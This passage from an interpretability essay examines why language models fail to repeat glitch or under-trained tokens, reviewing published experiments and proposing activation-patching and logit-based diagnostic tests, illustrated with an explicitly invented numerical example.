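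To separate the two problems, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and discarded the half that looked less trained. They then paired incomplete tokens that fit together but produce characters from different scripts, such as Devanagari and Chinese, because such pairs have probably never occurred in training. They also checked that the tokeniser turns the resulting text into those two tokens.

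The experiment used up to 100 pairs per model, with four prompts for each pair. One prompt asked the model to repeat the phrase, two asked what it meant, and the last asked for the output of Python code that printed it. A pair counted as a failure only if none of the model's four answers reproduced the phrase correctly.

The researchers used two controls. In the first, they replaced each incomplete token with a complete one of similar training rank. In the second, they kept the original text but retokenised it so that no token boundary fell inside a character. The table shows the percentage of phrases that failed.

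| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens of similar rank | Original text, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

A general lack of training is an unlikely explanation, since complete tokens of similar rank rarely failed in the first control. In the second, four of the five models could repeat many of the same strings when they were split into different tokens. Retokenisation helped even though it gave the model more tokens to copy, in a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce.

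Command R is the exception. All of its test phrases contained Hebrew, and 81 of the 100 also contained Korean. Jang and colleagues therefore tried 38 Hebrew and Korean phrases in Llama 3.1. Llama failed on 32 with the normal tokenisation and on 20 after retokenisation, so they concluded that the languages didn't explain Command R's result.

I think the languages may still explain part of it. Llama 3.1's failure rate after retokenisation was 53% on these phrases, close to Command R's 55% and far above the 5% in the main test. Hebrew and Korean together seem hard to repeat however the tokeniser splits them. But the Llama test isn't a close match, because no token in the better-trained half of Llama's vocabulary produces Hebrew characters.

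### Why would a familiar token fail beside an unfamiliar one?

Jang and colleagues suggest that the model learns incomplete tokens in too few contexts. An incomplete token can only appear next to tokens that supply the missing bytes. It is also ambiguous, since the bytes E0 A4 can begin up to 64 different characters, depending on the next byte. The model may therefore depend heavily on the usual neighbours and fail with an unusual one.

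This would be a failure in how the model's early layers combine pieces into words. One of Qwen2.5's answers fits this idea. When asked what "ट能" meant, it replaced "ट", which was split across two tokens, with the symbol for an unreadable character, but reproduced "能", which was whole. After retokenisation, it correctly described "ट" as a Devanagari consonant.

The fault could also be on the output side. To write "ट能" with the usual tokens, the model has to output E0 A4 and then a token that has probably never followed it in training. Common Devanagari endings could easily get higher scores, even if the early layers had read the phrase correctly. Retokenising the prompt might help by leading the model to write whole characters instead. We can't tell from the failure rates which explanation is right, because every prompt required the model to reproduce the phrase.

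Whether the vectors in these tests are sound is also debatable. Being in the better-trained half of a vocabulary is a loose standard, and a common token can have an input vector that works only beside its usual neighbours. The experiment does rule out fairly well that the model rarely saw the token.

Comparing a common pair with a rare one would distinguish this failure from ordinary under-training. For example, the token E0 A4 could be followed by a common Devanagari ending in one prompt and by the remaining bytes of "ट能" in another. If the token is under-trained, later layers should have trouble identifying the character in both cases. If the combination is the problem, a probe should be able to read the whole character from the state after the common ending but not after the rare one. Activation patching could then test the output vectors, which are good enough if the model writes the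 phrase correctly when it receives the state from the retokenised run.

### Correcting a string instead of copying it

A model may also replace an odd string with a more familiar one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this called Resisting Correction, which has 7,344 examples. Each prompt tells the model to repeat its input and gives examples of correct copies. The last sentence contains something unusual, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. When that sentence includes "prios", for example, the model passes if it gives " prios" a higher probability than " priors".

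Small models usually passed this test, while larger ones failed more often. The effect was stronger in GPT-3 and Anthropic models with extra training in following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about what correct text looks like, which are harder for the prompt to override. In some model families, accuracy recovered at the largest sizes, but Chinchilla was the only one of these whose largest model did better than its smallest.

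These results are old, and newer models can reason before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the test with different amounts of reasoning and found that all the models improved when they reasoned longer. A model that identifies the typo while reasoning may be able to keep it, though models may still make unwanted corrections.

Current small models still make many copying errors without such help. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy long random strings resembling encryption keys. Qwen3-4B copied 53.6% of them exactly, Qwen3-8B 67.2% and Ministral-8B 42.8%.

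For each token *x* that the model should have copied, they measured the margin

Δ = *z*ₓ − maxᵥ *z*ᵥ

where *z* is the logit and the maximum covers every token except *x*. If Δ is negative, the model writes something else. In Qwen3-8B, correct copies usually had large positive margins. When the model wrote a wrong token in the middle of a string, the right one was typically only just behind.

We would expect an under-trained token to miss by a much larger margin. At Δ = −0.1, the right token is about 90% as probable as the winner. For a token below Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold, the margin would be below −4.5 if the winner had a probability of 90%. A narrow miss means that the model has carried the token's identity to the last position and that the token's output vector can produce a logit close to the winner's.

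A small copying error doesn't show that the model was correcting the string, though. In one example, it copied "IPv" as "Ipv" in the middle of a random key. This replaced the more familiar spelling, used in names such as "IPv4", with a less familiar one, which is the opposite of what a correction would do.

The same paper introduces CopyGen, a tool that proposes tokens directly from the prompt and adjusts their margins with a small trained component. It raised Ministral-8B's score on the random keys to 100%. Since CopyGen reads the string from the prompt, this doesn't prove that the model's own final state contained every token. The improvement depended on the adjustment. Across all four of the paper's tasks, Ministral-8B averaged 49.85% on its own, 50.03% with CopyGen but no margin adjustment, and 76.87% with the full tool. Part of the gain came from stopping in the right place, which has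 little to do with any token's identity.

### Where a correction could happen

The experiments on ordinary copying suggest how the layers might introduce a correction. In Kaplan and colleagues' typo tests, Llama 2 7B often assembled the correctly spelt word from misspelt pieces, so the correct word may be available well before the model starts its answer.

An unwanted correction could then be a milder version of the paraphrasing that Feucht, Todd and colleagues saw when they removed token heads. The token heads would raise the score of " prios", but the concept heads and the model's general bias toward likely text would raise " priors" more. This account is only plausible, because none of these experiments tested whether a model can preserve a misspelling.

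One way to test whether a competing token caused the failure is to compare the probability of " prios" with and without the misspelt word earlier in the prompt. If the probability rises from one in a million to 30%, but " priors" gets 60%, the copying mechanism has greatly raised the probability of " prios" but not enough to make it the most likely token. If the token is under-trained, its probability should stay very low in both cases.

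If this account is right, removing the concept heads should help the model keep the typo, and the logit lens should show the misspelt pieces gaining probability in the later layers before the familiar word overtakes them. Neither should happen if the model can't identify the token.

Both problems may affect a fragment such as "bsite", which is a rare token and resembles the common word "website". Giving the model the tokens "b" and "site" instead would remove the rare token but leave the resemblance. If the model still answered "website", the resemblance would be the more likely cause.

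## How can the fault be located for a single token?

To locate the fault, a researcher can compare two runs of the model, one where the string is encoded as the glitch token and one where it is encoded as several ordinary tokens. If the model repeats the string correctly in the run with ordinary tokens, the researcher can move internal states from that run into the failing one and see which of them make the model repeat the string. No published study seems to do this layer by layer for glitch tokens, so the design below is a proposal based on established methods.

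### Activation patching

The general method, activation patching, needs two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one state, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, with the saved one.
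3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. Both of these prompts are in English, so patching between them can't show where the model represents the language, but patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt could. For a glitch token, the two prompts should differ only in how the string is tokenized.

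Researchers can patch in two directions. Restoring, or "denoising", puts a state from the successful run into the failing one and tests whether that state is enough to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or "noising", puts a state from the failing run into the successful one and tests whether the behaviour depends on the original state.

Restoring a component in the failing run and corrupting it in the successful run can give different results. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B both work. If both are wrong in the failing run, restoring A alone does not fix the answer because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the successful run. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one fixes the failing run, but corrupting only one does not break the successful run.

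To write a glitch token as its own ID, the model needs a usable final state and a usable output vector. Both could be bad, in which case fixing only one leaves the copy broken. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. That inference would be wrong when both are bad.

When the string is split into several tokens, the model may be able to copy it either token by token or as a whole word. Corrupting one of these routes might then leave the output unchanged, even if the model normally uses that route, because the other could still produce the string.

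### Scoring a patch

The usual score is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer:

*D* = *z*_right − *z*_wrong

To compare patches, we can calculate how much of the gap between the two original runs each patch closes:

*R* = (*D*_patched − *D*_failed) / (*D*_successful − *D*_failed)

*R* is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the difference.

When different scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds to the residual stream, so its contribution to a logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting probability. With all other logits fixed, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%.

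The choice of measure matters for under-trained tokens because their probabilities can be tiny. If a token starts with a probability of one in a billion, a patch that adds 8 to its logit raises that to only about one in 335,000. A test that checks whether the token ranks first would miss this large effect.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit stays the same. A patch that only damages the model tends to make all tokens more equally likely, which reduces the wrong answer's lead. Researchers should therefore also record the two logits separately.

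Conclusions can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt to make the model fail and which score they use, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding random noise to the embeddings, and suspect that some forms of corruption make results unreliable by putting the model in states it would not normally be in. They tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, and only in the restoring direction.

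A glitch token makes the model fail without any artificial corruption, but its states may be as unusual as corrupted states. If a researcher puts one of them into a successful run and the copy breaks, the cause could be general damage. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control. If it does as much harm as the glitch token's state, the break is little evidence about that particular token. The forum post *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposed inserting random vectors at the first layer, or later in the residual stream, to imitate glitch tokens, but reported no results.

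### A late patch can repair an early fault

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the failing prompt has random words in place of "Nobel Peace", restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, even though the head's output is still wrong.

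A state saved after layer 20 of a successful run includes the results of the first 20 layers. If inserting it into the failing run makes the model repeat the token, the failing run's state was already inadequate at that point, and the fault could be in the input embedding or in any of those 20 layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes patching activations, which shows where information starts to affect the output, from patching weights, which is meant to find the source of that information.

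Individual heads are harder to interpret than the whole residual stream. When a researcher disables a head, others may partly compensate. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. Some heads also consistently lower the right answer's score, so a patch that restores only the heads that raise it can appear to recover more than 100% of the performance. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream before moving to smaller components.

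### Results may not carry over to other models

*Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two steering methods based on activation patching in up to 36 models from 14 families. Both methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a single vector. A task vector is the model's internal state at one layer as it processes a prompt with examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The researchers inserted these vectors into prompts without examples for 11 tasks, such as translating words or naming capitals.

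The table shows how many model-task combinations reached a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produced. All results use the best layer for each combination.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a wider search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads.

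Transferring a whole task to a new prompt is probably harder than restoring one word in a nearly identical prompt, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often patching would fail as a diagnosis. But they are a good reason to test every layer in each model. A patch at layer 12 may restore a glitch token in Llama but have no effect in Qwen.

### Matching one token with several

The problem with the natural pair of prompts is that the glitch token takes up one position while its ordinary pieces take up several. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, handles unequal lengths by cutting the longer run to match the shorter one and copying states position by position. With a glitch token, this would put the first piece's state at the token's position and the second piece's state at the next position, which might hold a closing quotation mark.

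A better approach is to move only the last piece's state, since that is where early layers assemble a multi-token word. For each layer *k*, the researcher replaces the glitch token's state with the last piece's state from the same layer:

*x*ₖ(glitch token) ← *x*ₖ(last piece)

It also helps to add neutral tokens near the start of the shorter prompt, so that the glitch token and the last piece have the same position number. This is especially important in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding. The added tokens also line up the text that follows in the two prompts, so the researcher can patch later positions too.

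If the input vector is at fault, the patch's effect should change with depth. Before the first layer, the last piece's state contains only that piece, so patching it in would probably make the model write the piece alone. Once the early layers have assembled the string, the patch should let the model repeat it in full. The patch should stop working after the information has moved from the token's position to the answer position. For famous names in Qwen3-8B-Base, this happened mostly in the second half of the layers.

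If the patch doesn't work at any layer, the fault may come later, or the last piece's state may never contain the whole string. The second explanation is quite possible, since Kaplan and colleagues couldn't recover some multi-token words from any layer's state. As a control, the researcher should split ordinary single-token words into pieces and patch those in the same way. Only the layers where this works for most ordinary words provide much evidence about the glitch token.

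Corrupting the successful run takes more work. If the researcher replaces only the last piece's state, the model can still copy from the other pieces. The researcher therefore also has to stop the answer position from attending to those pieces, after checking that the model still copies the token when this is the only change.

Another option, which avoids unequal lengths, is to move activations between two models that receive the same input, as *Weight Patching* describes. One model could be the original and the other a copy with an edited input vector that lets it repeat the token. Patching would then show where the edited vector starts to affect the answer. This only works for tokens that such an edit can repair, and the results are easiest to interpret in a model with untied embeddings, where the edit doesn't change the output vector.

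### Asking the model to name a state

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to make a model describe its own internal states. They take the state *h* at one layer and position of a source prompt and insert it into a different prompt, at layer *l** and position *i**:

*h*(*i**, *l**) ← *f*(*h*)

Here *f* is an optional conversion, needed, for example, when the state comes from another model. The remaining layers then run as usual. In one version, the second prompt contains random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a placeholder where the state goes. These examples encourage the model to write the token that the inserted state represents.

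From layer 10 onwards, this prompt predicted a model's next token better than the logit lens or the tuned lens in all four models tested, which had between 6 and 13 billion parameters. One of them, GPT-J, has many of the original glitch tokens, but the experiment didn't include them.

Other prompts elicit a description. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted states from the last token of "Alexander the Great" into such a prompt, the model described Great Britain for states from early layers, the Great Depression for later ones, and Alexander the Great for still later ones.

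For a glitch token, the researcher would transplant the state at the token's position after each layer. Inserting the token's input vector before the first layer is just another repetition test, because the token's ID would supply the same vector. If the model fails that test but succeeds with the state taken after layer 8, the first eight layers have made the token easier to identify.

A success doesn't prove that the transplanted state contained all the information, because later layers may add some. For example, they might complete a familiar string from its first half. They can't get anything more from the original prompt, though, because the transplant removes the state from that context.

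A failure is harder to interpret, because the model still needs either a working output vector for the token or knowledge of its spelling to repeat it. Asking for facts about the token avoids this problem, as long as the model knows something about the string. With "fortawesome", a researcher could compare the glitch token's state with the last piece's state from the same layer. If only the last piece's state leads to a description of an icon library, the glitch token's state probably lacks the information that identifies it.

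### A two-by-two test

The first test should be a simpler one that needs the model's logits but no changes to its internal states. The researcher gives the model the string either as the glitch token's ID or as smaller tokens, and scores each answer in two ways.

The model passes the string score if it writes exactly the right text, whatever tokens it uses. It passes the ID score if the glitch token has the highest logit at the start of the answer, ignoring any other token that begins the right string. Counting those tokens would fail a model that was about to write the string correctly in pieces.

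The possible faults predict these results:

| Fault | ID in, ID scored | ID in, string scored | Pieces in, ID scored | Pieces in, string scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vector only | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Output vector only, model knows the spelling | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Output vector only, model doesn't know the spelling | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Both vectors | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
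| Later layers mishandle the string in either form | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The test doesn't edit any vectors, so it also works in models with tied embeddings. It requires a split that the model can read. Some tokens, such as single bytes, have no such split, and a poor split can make even an ordinary word fail. If all four results are failures, the researcher should try other splits before concluding that the fault is in the later layers.

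If the model can repeat the string when it is given as smaller pieces but not as the single token ID, this suggests a fault in the token's input vector. But the early layers could also be mishandling a distinctive vector. These explanations are hard to separate even in principle, because whether a vector is usable depends on the layers that process it.

The test also can't distinguish a fault in both vectors from an output fault in a token whose spelling the model doesn't know. A matching question could help. The prompt would show the glitch token, then ask which of two options matches it, the same token or a different glitch token. The model only has to answer A or B, so it doesn't need the token's output vector or its spelling. If it does no better than chance but answers the same question correctly for ordinary tokens, the input vector is probably part of the problem. A correct answer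 shows that the model can tell the tokens apart, but copying may require more than that.

### What published experiments already cover

Existing studies cover three of the four measurements, though not together on the same tokens. Land and Bartolo gave models the token's ID and measured the probability of that ID. Tang and colleagues' *GlitchPatch* experiments gave models either the ID or smaller tokens, but scored only the output string. The missing measurement is the token's own logit when the model is given the string as smaller tokens. Recording it would be a small addition to the *GlitchPatch* experiments and would provide direct evidence about output vectors.

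The closest published experiment to a vector swap is Tang and colleagues' GlitchEdit, which edits glitch tokens' input vectors. It doesn't test the output vector separately or follow the edited vector through the layers. Its effect on questions about entities is especially useful here, since answering them doesn't require the token's output vector. In the *GlitchPatch* comparison, these were the average results across five models:

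| Change | Accuracy on entity questions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7% |
| Late-layer neuron adjustment (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.2% |
| Edited input vector (GlitchEdit) | 51.4% |
| Trained late-layer adapters (*GlitchCleaner*) | 58.4% |
| Smaller tokens (*GlitchPatch*) | 69.3% |

Editing the input vector helped less than a third as much as using smaller tokens, perhaps because mixing neighbours often produces a poor vector.

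The adapters helped more than GlitchEdit, even though they change only the later layers. This doesn't show that the fault is in those layers, because a late repair can compensate for an early fault.

### An invented example

Suppose a model with 32 layers has a glitch token " Quillvane", which can also be written as " Quill" and "vane". When asked to repeat it, the model writes " Apple". All the numbers in this example are invented. The logits at the start of the answer are:

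| Input | " Quillvane" | " Quill" | " Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch ID | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| Two pieces | −2 | 13 | 5 |

When the input contains the glitch ID, the model fails both scores. When the input contains the pieces instead, the model writes " Quill" and then "vane", so it passes the string score. It still fails the ID score because " Apple" beats " Quillvane" by 7, even when we ignore " Quill".

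As a control, the researcher gives the model " Birthday" split into " Birth" and "day". The single token " Birthday" still gets a logit of 12, so splitting a word doesn't normally keep its single token from scoring well. The pattern therefore suggests that " Quillvane" has a bad output vector, and perhaps a bad input vector too. On the matching question, the model picks the right option in 52 of 100 trials for " Quillvane", which is about chance, compared with 97 of 100 for ordinary tokens. A bad input vector is therefore likely as well.

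The researcher then moves the state of "vane" from the successful run to the position of " Quillvane" in the failing run. The difference *D* between " Quill" and " Apple" is −8 in the failing run and 8 in the successful one.

| Layer of the patch | " Quill" | " Apple" | *D* | Gap closed (*R*) | Model writes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3 | 11 | −8 | 0% | " Apple" |
| Before layer 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 44% | "vane" |
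| After layer 8 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 88% | " Quill" |
| After layer 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 75% | " Quill" |
| After layer 24 | 3 | 11 | −8 | 0% | " Apple" |

Patching before layer 1 closes 44% of the gap, but only because the logit of " Apple" falls. The logit of " Quill" doesn't change, and the model copies the last piece by itself. Patching after layer 8 does help, raising the logit of " Quill" by 8. The later layers can evidently write the string if they receive a suitable state. Patching after layer 24 is too late, probably because the answer position has already read from the token's position.

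The logit of " Quillvane" remains at −2 after the successful patches, which is consistent with a bad output vector. If the model has untied embeddings, the researcher can test this by giving the token a new output vector, as Kaplan and colleagues did for new vocabulary entries, and rerunning the prompt with the two pieces. If the logit rises to 12, the final state contained enough information to select the token, and the old output vector was at fault.

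The new vector also needs a control, because any long enough vector pointing along that one final state would give " Quillvane" the highest logit there. The new vector should also give " Quillvane" the highest logit in differently worded requests to repeat the string, and a low logit when the model has to repeat other words.
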